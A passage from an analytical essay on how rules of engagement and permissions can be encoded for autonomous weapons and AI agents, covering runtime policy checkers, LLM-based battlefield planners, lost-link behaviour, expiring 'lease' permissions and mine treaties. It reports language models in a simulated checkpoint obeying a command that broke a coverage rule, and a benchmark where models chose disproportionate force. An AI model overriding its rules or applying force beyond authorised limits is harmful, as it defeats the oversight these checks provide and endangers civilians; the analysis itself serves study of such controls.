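Newer rule-checkers are designed for AI agents in general, not weapons. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a program that intercepts each action before an agent takes it. FORGE releases the action only if the policy yields "allow" and does not also yield "deny". Users can write the policy in Datalog, a simple logic language that guarantees a verdict, or have it translated from ordinary English. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a similar checker, AgenticRei, which typically takes under a millisecond to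 reach one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit or "default-deny". *Teaching AI to understand ethical rules* (Oxford, 2024) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA has started a programme, CODORD, to translate obligations and permissions into logic.

Another approach is to leave the rules in English and give them to a language model. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a simulated military checkpoint with four gates. When a command arrives, a search program picks the three rules whose wording is most similar to it. A language model reads these rules along with the current positions of the drones and robots, and proposes actions. A "JudgeLLM" then checks the proposal against the rules.

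The researchers gave ten commands to each of four small open models. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in the category that tested whether models followed the rules. One command was to send everything to the east gate at once, although a rule required at least one machine at each gate. Some models obeyed and left the other gates uncovered.

These success rates are very rough because each model was tested on only ten commands. The tasks mainly involved moving machines and warning vehicles off, so they provide little evidence about decisions to fire. The JudgeLLM is the same model with a different prompt, so it may well repeat the first model's misunderstanding. The search step might also fail to show the model a relevant rule, since a command to stop "the truck beside the clinic" shares almost no words with a rule against force "within 500 metres of any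 hospital".

### One rule run through a checker

Suppose a commander issues the rule "engage vehicles that show hostile intent, outside 500 metres of a hospital". In the governor's format it becomes an obligation and a prohibition:

> Obligation: the target is a vehicle AND the vehicle shows hostile intent.
>
> Prohibition: the vehicle is 500 metres or less from a hospital.

Applying the prohibition comes down to a measurement, although the programmer still has choices to make. If the system measures 520 metres with a standard error of 15 metres, there is about a 9% chance that the vehicle is really inside the limit. Requiring a reading of at least 550 metres cuts that chance to well under 1%. The vehicle may also be moving. If it is driving towards the hospital at 60 kilometres an hour, it covers about 170 metres during a missile's ten-second flight, so it could be 600 metres away at launch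 and only 430 at impact. The programmer must also decide whether to measure from the hospital's walls or its map coordinates, and somebody has to keep the list of hospitals up to date, but a surveyor could check the answers to all these questions.

No one can measure hostile intent the way a surveyor measures land. The Sanremo Handbook treats no checklist of signs as conclusive, but a programmer still has to write one. Suppose the checklist counts a vehicle as hostile if it approaches a checkpoint at more than 60 kilometres an hour and ignores a warning. The table shows how the checker would treat four invented vehicles.

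| Vehicle | Distance from hospital | Fast approach and warning ignored? | Verdict | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 900 m | Yes | Engage | Gunmen are attacking the checkpoint |
| Family car | 900 m | Yes | Engage | A father is rushing an injured child to hospital |
| Van | 900 m | No | Hold fire | A bomber is driving slowly to avoid suspicion |
| Pickup | 400 m | Yes | Hold fire | Gunmen are attacking the checkpoint |

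The checker handles distance correctly in all four cases. It cannot tell the first pickup from the family car, because they match on everything it measures. Checking for more signs, such as a visible weapon or an intercepted radio call, would reduce the errors, but each new sign would also have innocent explanations.

A machine-learning classifier might instead give the car a hostile-intent score of 0.92. That score would reflect people's judgement of other vehicles rather than a direct measurement of intent, because the classifier would have learned from past incidents that people had labelled as hostile or innocent. A language model can interpret "hostile intent" without a checklist, but its interpretation may change with the wording of the report it receives.

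The commander could also split the rule between a person and the machine. The person would watch the road, decide whether the vehicle showed hostile intent, and enter the answer. The machine would check the distance.

### Vague terms, uncertain data and unforeseen cases

"Hostile intent" is hard to apply partly because the term is vague. Better sensors would not fix this, because two officers who saw everything could still disagree. Civilian rules can be vague too. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses an attempt to prove that an uncrewed aircraft follows the Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words of civil aviation regulation. Some passages had several possible readings, and formalising the whole text would have been impractical, so the researchers formalised only part of it. Arkin was more optimistic, telling Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is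 so explicit in many cases". That seems right for a rule about distance or a fixed boundary, but much less convincing for a rule about intent.

Uncertain sensor data can make a rule hard to apply even when its terms are clear. Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, explains that the law forbids attacking a person if a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would be too doubtful to go ahead. He thinks software could estimate how likely a target is to be lawful. Deciding how much doubt should stop an attack is harder, because the law tolerates more doubt in a fierce battle than in a quiet town. He wants human operators to set the acceptable level of doubt for the circumstances.

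Even a well-chosen threshold can mislead if the checker applies it to one fact at a time. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the object is a vehicle, 95% sure that it is far enough from the hospital and 90% sure of hostile intent. Each fact passes a 90% threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81

so the checker would approve an attack with nearly a one-in-five chance of breaking the rule. A better program would calculate the combined probability, but that becomes difficult when the facts depend on one another. Ten uncertain yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A researcher on ASIMOV, a DARPA project to measure how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult situations, told The New Republic that treating doubt as probability "explodes computationally really quickly".

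Rules can also conflict. If the ROE contain a second rule, to defend the hospital, the system is both obliged to fire on a hostile vehicle driving up to the entrance and prohibited from doing so. Arkin's governor holds fire, because its prohibitions always override obligations. AgenticRei lets the drafter rank the rules. Either method produces a decision, but it may not be the one the commander would have made. A soldier who noticed the conflict in time could ask headquarters.

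Cases that no one foresaw are harder to guard against. If nothing in the policy applies, a default of no fire is right, as it is for human forces under the Handbook. But an unforeseen case can still satisfy every condition in a rule. Suppose the pickup speeding towards the checkpoint is carrying prisoners tied up in the back by the gunmen, and no rule covers hostages. The checker finds a vehicle, apparent hostile intent and a distance of 900 metres, so the default does not apply.

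### Consistency, emotion and judgement

Despite these problems, there are serious reasons to encode the rules that can be encoded. A checker gives the same verdict on the same facts, unaffected by fatigue or a desire to avenge comrades. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that machines could make firing decisions more controlled, because panic and vengeance often make soldiers' failings worse. Arkin adds that a robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can program it to let itself be destroyed rather than endanger civilians.

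In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was descending to attack. The ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. As Schmitt notes, the error was human, and the official investigation pointed to stress and an unconscious distortion of the data. An automatic check of whether the aircraft was descending would have contradicted the crew.

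Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, objects that a machine without fear or anger also lacks compassion, which sometimes stops people from killing civilians. Schmitt replies that emotions have also driven people to atrocities. Both are right, but neither shows how often these effects occur. Using a machine also does not remove human emotion entirely. If an angry commander sets a low threshold for hostile intent, every drone in the fleet will apply it consistently.

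A system that applies encoded rules can also record each check. AgenticRei stores a digital fingerprint of the policy in force, so an investigator can establish which rules applied. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes digital signatures to prevent anyone from altering such logs. But AgenticRei records only the names of the facts it used, not their values, so an investigator would learn that the check used distance but not whether the reading was 520 metres or 5,200.

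The strongest objection to full encoding concerns proportionality. A computer can estimate the expected civilian harm, and US forces already use a standard method that accounts for factors such as the weapon's blast and the likelihood that civilians are in nearby buildings. But Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that the estimate only determines how senior the approving commander must be. That commander still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which depends on the state of the war. An attack that destroys a headquarters and kills five civilians may be proportionate early in a conflict but excessive once the enemy is close to defeat.

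Schmitt and Thurnher nevertheless think that commanders could set limits in advance, such as the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed in destroying a tank. They consider one civilian death per tank generally reasonable in intense fighting. Such a limit would have to be either very cautious or adjustable as the situation changed. They also argue that the legal standard for both people and machines is reasonableness, not perfection.

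This answers the objection only in part. A preset limit, like the governor's harm table, stores a person's judgement of proportionality for the machine to look up later. That may be acceptable for a short mission against tanks in a desert, where little is likely to change, but over a longer mission in a city the judgement may be out of date by the time the machine uses it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) also warns that when AI systems advise commanders, turning assessments of proportionality into numbers can narrow the commanders' own judgement.

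Language models do not yet solve the problem. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on military decisions and found that disproportionate force was the most common kind of legal violation, at 38% of the total.

The other main objection is that a correct check on wrong data can still approve a wrong attack. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this against Arkin's governor. In wars where fighters wear no uniform, even people find it very hard to tell them from civilians, and the governor applies its rules only after that distinction has been made. If the recognition software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor can apply every rule perfectly and still permit an attack on the farmer. Arkin's group did propose that a robot should manoeuvre for a better view when its classification is uncertain, but this doesn't help when the software assigns high confidence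 to a wrong label.

### Veto or approval

The damage such errors can do depends on whether a person must also approve each attack. If so, the machine has only a veto, and its mistakes can at worst block a lawful attack or fail to stop a wrong one that the person has already approved. If the weapon instead fires as soon as the check succeeds, passing the check counts as approval. Arkin's prototype worked this way. Its governor was meant to be a second check on decisions to attack, but in the simulation those decisions came from control software that tried to attack everything it recognised.

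Suppose a force considers 1,000 attacks, of which 50 would be wrong. A human reviewer approves 10% of the wrong ones, and a checker passes 20% of the wrong ones it sees.

- With the human alone, 5 wrong attacks go ahead.
- With the human followed by the machine's veto, 1 goes ahead.
- With the machine alone, 10 go ahead.

The same checker prevents four wrong attacks when it can veto the reviewer's approvals, but adds five when it replaces the reviewer. The benefit of the veto depends on the reviewer staying alert. If the reviewer relaxes, expecting the machine to catch any mistakes, and approves half of the wrong attacks, 25 reach the checker and 5 get through, as many as an alert reviewer would let through without the machine. The calculation also assumes that the human and the machine make independent errors, which is unlikely if both rely on the same blurred camera image.

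In *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), the weapon carries out an attack if the rules expressly allow it and holds fire if they forbid it. If the rules do neither, the system invites a human operator to carry out the attack. This avoids treating the absence of a prohibition as permission, but an operator who accepts the invitation still needs authority from another source.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes turning ROE and the commander's intent into clauses that a machine enforces, after a legal officer has reviewed them. For certain attacks, several designated officers would each have a separately administered electronic interlock, and the weapon could fire only if every required interlock returned "allow", so one hacked component could not authorise force by itself. But the proposal would also apply the commander's judgement "at the speed of the system", which leaves no time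 for an officer to look at the target. The interlocks would be applying decisions that the officers had made earlier, and all of them could return "allow" on the basis of the same wrong data. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and its example of an enforced mission plan is for a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

A pass from any of these checkers means that the written conditions appear to hold, but it is not a new permission. A commander who lets a pass trigger the weapon has therefore approved in advance everything the checker might let through, including its mistakes.

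Requiring human approval for some attacks can hide how much the machine still decides. Anderson and colleagues imagine a weapon that fires by itself unless its software estimates that collateral damage will exceed a set level, in which case a senior officer must approve the attack. The officer therefore reviews only the attacks that the software identifies as dangerous. If the software overlooks a family sheltering in a cellar, its estimate stays below the limit and the weapon fires without the officer's approval.

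## Does the permission lapse when the link to the operator is lost?

A weapon can refer a doubtful attack to an officer only while it has a working link to one. Links fail often, because an enemy jams them, a hill blocks them or the weapon flies out of range. A drafter can easily overlook this, as in the invented permission for the radar-hunting munition. It required an operator to monitor the munition and be able to abort the attack, but the munition had to disarm itself only if it left Box 4 or had found no radar by 02:40. If the link fails at 02:10 while the munition is inside Box 4, neither condition is met, so it stays armed even though nobody can monitor it or stop it.

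On a strict reading, the permission has lapsed because one of its conditions no longer holds. That is probably the better reading, but the condition exists only in writing, and the munition will go on searching unless engineers have programmed a response to a lost link.

### Four responses to a lost link

Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack supply lorries on a stretch of road, and the link fails when the drone is two kilometres away. Its designers could have programmed it to respond in any of four ways.

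A drone that loses its link to the operator can stop its attack and return, circle, land or crash somewhere safe. In that case, the permission to attack lapses with the link. The designers must also decide what happens if the link comes back a minute later. If the drone resumes the attack by itself, it acts on a permission that has lapsed. To prevent this, the operator would have to review the current situation and grant permission again.

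A drone that loses its link can continue to attack a lorry that the operator has already selected. The permission still holds and still covers only that lorry, although nobody can now call off the attack. This design needs a rule for what the drone does if the lorry disappears behind trees. If the drone picks the next similar lorry, it has gone beyond the operator's choice.

After losing its link, the weapon can continue a search that a commander approved before launch, for example for any lorry of a certain military type on a particular stretch of road until 15:00. No operator was going to choose the lorry, so the loss of the link does not remove the basis for the attack. But the commander must have judged beforehand that the search would be lawful with nobody watching. If the approval relied on an operator who could veto each strike, it does not cover the search once the operator can no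 longer do so.

The drone can also switch to selecting targets alone when the link fails. Before the failure, a person had to choose each lorry. Now the drone chooses, so the failure has widened what it may do. If a commander with the authority to approve the switch did so in advance, this is pre-delegation, meaning permission granted ahead of time for use if a stated event occurs. If nobody approved it, the switch is a form of self-authorisation.

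The last two designs look identical from the ground, because in both a drone with no link attacks a lorry that no person picked. Only the orders and software settings from before the launch would show which design was used.

Designers also have to define when a link counts as lost. The operator's video may be three seconds old, and a lorry at 60 km/h moves 50 metres in that time. Or the video may reach the operator while the operator's commands fail to reach the drone. A drone that treats the link as lost only when all communication stops would carry on in both cases, with an operator who appears to be supervising it but cannot do so properly.

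### The US directive before and after 2023

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 contained an explicit rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The Department of Defense required these weapons to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The lorry-hunting drone could therefore return or finish its attack on the chosen lorry, but it could not look for another.

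Semi-autonomous weapons that met this condition could go through ordinary procurement, while those that did not had to go through senior review but were not banned outright.

The 2023 version replaced the 2012 text and omits the sentence, so the old rule is no longer the department's current wording. Other provisions preserve much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone built to choose its own targets when the link fails is plainly intended to do so. The Department of Defense also exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons, but designers could hardly claim that exemption for a mode that begins when the link to the operator is lost.

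The change matters more for accidents. Suppose the drone has no autonomous mode, but a software fault makes it lock on to a new lorry after a burst of jamming. The 2012 rule described that behaviour, so testers could check for it. Under the 2023 text, the fault would not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what the drone's makers intended. Only the general duty to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" would apply, though the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. The revision the White House ordered in June 2026 could bring back a specific rule.

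Neither version settles whether the permission lapses for a weapon that officials approved as autonomous from the start. The 2012 rule protected an operator's selection of targets, but no operator selects the targets of such a weapon. People who launch a Harpy, for example, never expect to choose the radar it attacks. The directive's rule on stopping or asking an operator doesn't settle the question either, because a weapon can lose its link and still stay within all the limits the commander intended. Whether those limits included continuous supervision depends on what the commander wanted, which is another reason to put the commander's intent in writing.

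A supervised autonomous weapon is a harder case because its operators must be able to stop an engagement in time, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Jamming is a listed cause of failure, so a weapon supervised only by radio seems to need another way to stop, such as a timer. This is an inference from two definitions, and a manufacturer might argue that a radio link well protected against jamming is enough.

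### Why jamming makes both answers costly

If permission always lapses with the link, a defender can use a jammer as an air-defence weapon, placing it beside a fuel depot to send every attacking drone home without firing a shot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes dependence on the operator link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. When electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth cuts the link, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course.

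Militaries have a strong incentive to remove that weakness. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. A single attack with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by its onboard camera, can occupy three to six people.

If permission survives the loss of the link, jamming leaves the weapon to attack without supervision. Armies jam the places they want to defend, which often have civilians living or working nearby. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the operator's video is most useful because it might show a bus stopping at the depot gate. If a ceasefire begins during the flight, the order to turn back will not arrive.

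Giving a drone broader permission to use force when the link fails is worse still. The drone would then enter its least restricted mode whenever a hill blocked the signal or either side's jammers disrupted it. An enemy who knew about the design might jam the drone over a place where a mistaken attack would discredit the side that launched it.

Letting a drone that loses its link continue only against a target already selected is a compromise. A drone flying at 150 km/h that locks on to a lorry from 500 metres away reaches it in 12 seconds. Jamming near the target then doesn't stop the attack, and the operator loses control only for those 12 seconds. A bus could still arrive in that time, but the risk is much smaller than in a ten-minute search, and a person has seen the actual lorry.

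### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Both armies have widely adopted something close to this compromise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision has been used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian drone officer, says in РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* that the drone captures and follows the target over the final metres, and a person gives the command to strike. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes semi-autonomous drones that can navigate by themselves and complete a strike under jamming after a person has chosen the target.

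Jamming also affects satellite navigation, which is separate from the operator link. The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia uses this method because it wants to rely less on satellite positioning, which Ukraine has disrupted effectively, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone can navigate this way without choosing its own targets, so camera navigation alone is not evidence of an autonomous weapon.

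However, Ukrainian intelligence has also attributed target selection to the V2U, though the extent of this capability is uncertain. CSIS reports that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia coming closest. Later in the same paper, it reports that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible only if "end-to-end" requires more than selecting and attacking a target. It does appear to require more, since the paper describes a machine that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack.

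### The "Terminator" test

Two reports from 2026 go further than final guidance. Neither clearly shows a weapon that lost its link in flight.

The first account appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told the magazine about a single combat test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then entered "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched an area and attacked what it found. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

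Later accounts changed an important detail by suggesting that the software took over because the link to the operator failed. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, in Homeland Security Newswire, describes the drones as "cut off from their communications link", after which they relied on onboard AI. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, wrote that they lost contact with the operator after entering the area. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all", and reports that the people who sent the drones had deliberately put them in autonomous mode. On his account, somebody approved the search before launch, with no plan to supervise it.

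The evidence for the killings is largely one man's word. Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, reports that Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test and that no recording of the attacks exists. The people who ran the test inferred from the later inspection that the drones had killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck. Artillery or piloted drones could have done the same damage near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where the test reportedly took place.

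The date of the test is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy placed it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the interview. He makes drones for a living and was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, so he had some reason to present the technology as effective. The claim may still be true, but outsiders have no independent evidence for it, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test.

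It is equally unclear who gave permission for the test, which an unnamed military unit carried out. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and the government's position requires a person to identify and confirm the target. If that prohibition applied at the time, the test needed an exception from someone entitled to grant one. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that everything the drones found in the area would be destroyed. If he meant this literally, the permission specified an area but no real target profile, and would have covered a medic or a wounded soldier as well as the truck.

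### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The second report is a New York Times investigation, published on 24 August 2026, of a Russian drone attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and investigators told the newspaper that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

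They gave several reasons for this conclusion:

- The Molniya drones whose wreckage they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.
- One module was unencrypted, and investigators found terrain images on it and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

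The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that it chose its target, because a drone following terrain images to a fixed point would show the same signs. The claim that the drone chose its target therefore depends mainly on the code and the Ukrainian experts' reading of it.

Reporters saw and photographed two other drones and the modules inside them, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its modules. That establishes what hardware the drones carried, but not what the software did on 6 July. The technical findings also come from one side in the war. They are still considerably stronger than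 the evidence for the Terminator test, because investigators have physical wreckage and data that others could examine.

The three people died because the drone failed to reach its target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. An operator watching the video might have steered around the building or broken off the attack, although piloted drones crash too. The drone had no antenna, so it could not have received an abort order after launch.

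A drone like this has no link to its operator, so jamming commands cannot stop it. People in Zaporizhzhia have instead put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says the country has tested its own system for selecting targets without an operator, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza reported in August that no deaths were known from those tests. Tom's Hardware, in its account of Fedorov's remarks, also says that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024, but does not make clear whether this came from him. That claim may repeat Kokhanovskyy's story, so it should not count as confirmation.

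### A permission that expires unless someone renews it

An abort order is useless if jamming blocks it. A time limit works without any message, so a commander can arrange for silence to end the permission. Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement a lease, and states long ago accepted a cruder version of the idea for certain mines and torpedoes that must become harmless. For a drone, it could work like this:

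1. Before launch, the operator loads a permission to attack that expires after a short time.
2. While the operator still approves, the control station sends a renewal every few seconds. Each renewal carries a digital signature and a number, so that an enemy cannot forge one or replay an old one.
3. The drone checks the signature and number and restarts its timer. It uses its own clock, since jamming may also cut off satellite time.
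4. If the timer runs out, the drone disarms its warhead and stops, returns or waits.

To revoke the permission, the operator sends an abort order and stops sending renewals. The permission ends as soon as the order arrives or, if it doesn't arrive, when the timer runs out.

The difficulty is choosing the expiry time. Suppose the drone flies at 150 km/h and the operator revokes the permission just after a renewal, as jamming begins. With a five-minute expiry, the drone can fly

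150 × 5/60 = 12.5 km

on a permission that its operator has already revoked. It could cross a front line or reach the next town in that time. A 20-second expiry cuts the distance to about 830 metres, but a 30-second jam then ends the mission if expiry means going home.

To be sure of surviving a jam, the expiry time must be at least as long as the jam plus two renewal intervals, because the jam can begin just before one renewal and end just after another. With renewals every five seconds, the choices look like this:

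| Expiry time | Farthest flight on a revoked permission | Longest jam the mission is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.83 km | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 2.5 km | 50 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 12.5 km | 4 minutes 50 seconds |

The longer a drone can withstand jamming, the farther it can fly without valid permission. An enemy can still defeat all three settings by jamming for six minutes. Renewal therefore doesn't remove the tactical problem, but it gives the commander a definite limit to choose and defend. A limit of 12.5 km may be acceptable over open sea, while even 830 metres may be too far in a city.

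Designers can improve the trade-off by separating permission to fly from permission to attack. When the 20-second timer runs out, the drone could disarm and circle instead of going home. After a 30-second jam, the operator would look at the video and grant a new permission to attack. The mission could then continue, provided that the drone had somewhere safe to wait, but the drone would use more fuel and face a greater risk of being shot down.

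If the control station sends the renewals automatically, they show only that the radio works, and the operator may have fallen asleep or left the room. If the operator has to press a button every five seconds, the press will soon become a habit and be little evidence of continuing approval. A better arrangement might use automatic renewals during the flight to the area and require a deliberate one shortly before the attack, when the operator can see the target.

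Even then, the permission can expire too late to prevent all harm. A drone that disarms two seconds before impact will still hit something, and its airframe and battery can injure people even if the warhead does not explode.

### Permission granted in advance for silence

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. If an attack destroyed the leadership, nobody would be left to order a response, and an enemy might attack for that reason. Britain and the Soviet Union both prepared for this by granting permission in advance.

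Each new British prime minister writes letters of last resort, one for each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Each letter tells the submarine's commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the people who could order a nuclear strike. It stays sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The contents are secret, but the reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to place the submarine under an ally's command.

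If the crew loses contact, it must establish through a series of checks that the government has gone before the commander may act on the letter. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. These checks can take hours or longer. Once opened, the letter may order the commander not to attack.

The Soviet Perimeter system, which came into service in the mid-1980s, used machines for part of this process. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with people who worked on it, and accounts differ on how automatic it was. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman writes that launch authority passed to a small crew of duty officers in a protected bunker if three conditions were met: the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions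 on Soviet territory. The crew could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the crew, but in Hoffman's account they kept people in the chain.

Both arrangements treat silence as ambiguous, since either a broken aerial or a destroyed capital can cause it. They therefore require other evidence before anyone may use the permission. A drone that starts choosing its own targets whenever its link fails needs no such evidence. Its trigger is also far more common, since a submarine crew may never face the situation that the letter describes, whereas drone crews at the front can lose their links every day. Drones permitted to choose targets after losing a link would quickly come to operate that way routinely.

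The cases also differ in who receives the permission. Britain gives it in advance to a commander who can doubt the evidence, wait or refuse. In Hoffman's account, Perimeter's machines determined whether the conditions had been met, but then passed authority to officers who could still decline to launch. When a weapon selects its own targets after losing its link, there is no person left to make the decision.

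This comparison does not count against every pre-delegation to machines. People can also panic or misread silence, and a ship's automatic gun should probably keep defending the crew when the ship loses contact with headquarters. That case is easier because the crew is still beside the gun and can switch it off.

For a drone, the closest equivalent to the nuclear arrangements would be passing control to another person. A second operator, either nearer the target or using a relay aircraft, could take over if the first operator's link failed. Commanders would have to give that operator engagement authority before the mission, along with enough information to judge the target. If the jamming blocks the second operator too, the drone still needs one of the four responses.

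## Does the permission survive the loss of a platform or a change of context?

A weapon can keep its link to the operator and still leave the ship, vehicle or situation for which a commander approved it. States first dealt with this problem at sea. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines that had drifted out of their minefields kept sinking neutral ships. To prevent this, governments meeting at The Hague adopted the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII, which came into force in January 1910.

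A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, so nobody chooses the ship. Article 1, in the text that the US State Department published, forbids:

- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings
- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they miss.

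A mine that breaks its cable has the same explosive and trigger, but it is in a different place. The people who laid it expected enemy warships in one stretch of water and made no such judgement about the water it drifts into. A simple switch can disarm the mine, as required, when the cable goes slack, so nobody has to judge whether the next ship is a warship.

The rules are weaker for a mine that stays anchored. If its owners can no longer watch it, they must warn shipowners of the danger zone, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". They also promise to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time and to remove their mines after the war.

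Hague VIII applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to signals such as a ship's magnetic field or noise. The article still credits it with influencing the customary law on sea mines.

### Mines that switch themselves off

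States expressed the same idea in numbers for land mines in the 1996 *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, better known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations listed 106 parties in 2025.

Its strictest limits cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, called self-deactivation, that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

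Out of 1,000 scattered mines, up to 100 may therefore still be live after a month, but only one after four months. If none of those 100 destroys itself late, the back-up has to work in at least 99 of them. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must generally meet the same limits, unless they lie in a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor.

The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines sets a limit based on purpose rather than a fixed date. As far as feasible, the mines must have a back-up that stops them working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. This comes close to ending the permission when the reason for it ends. But a back-up that relies on a battery running down can't detect that the enemy has retreated, so the designer has to guess in advance how long the purpose will last.

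Both treaties require the weapon to end the danger without a message from anyone. Amended Protocol II also limits how often the mechanism may fail and requires a second one that works in a different way. Designers of autonomous weapons could add a similar backup, such as a separate battery that powers only the fuse and runs out soon after the planned end of the search. But the treaty's limits would allow far too many failures for drones, because a drone flying at 150 km/h can be 25 km away in ten minutes, while a mine that fails to destroy itself stays roughly where its owners recorded it.

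Neither treaty applies to most autonomous weapons. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. A drone in flight does not fit this definition, but one that lands beside a road and waits for the next lorry arguably does, although lawyers could dispute whether anyone has "placed" it there.

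### The pilot who ejects

Unlike a mine, which stays with its explosive, a pilot can survive the loss of the aircraft. In April 2026 the US Air Force lost an F-15E over Iran, and the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

Suppose a pilot has permission to bomb a bridge but has to eject on the way. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. A pilot who lands in enemy territory must also get a chance to surrender, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. They remain a combatant, so the enemy must treat them as a prisoner of war if it captures them. They also keep the right to defend themselves.

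The permission for the air mission does not extend to fighting on the ground. It allowed an attack on one bridge with certain bombs, after staff had estimated the effects, and does not cover a raid on the bridge's guards with a pistol. Under the Sanremo Handbook's default, the pilot may use force against the guards only in self-defence unless another rule authorises more. For example, if the government has declared the enemy army hostile and allowed all its own forces to attack it, the pilot may shoot a sentry under that separate permission, which applies to every soldier in the theatre.

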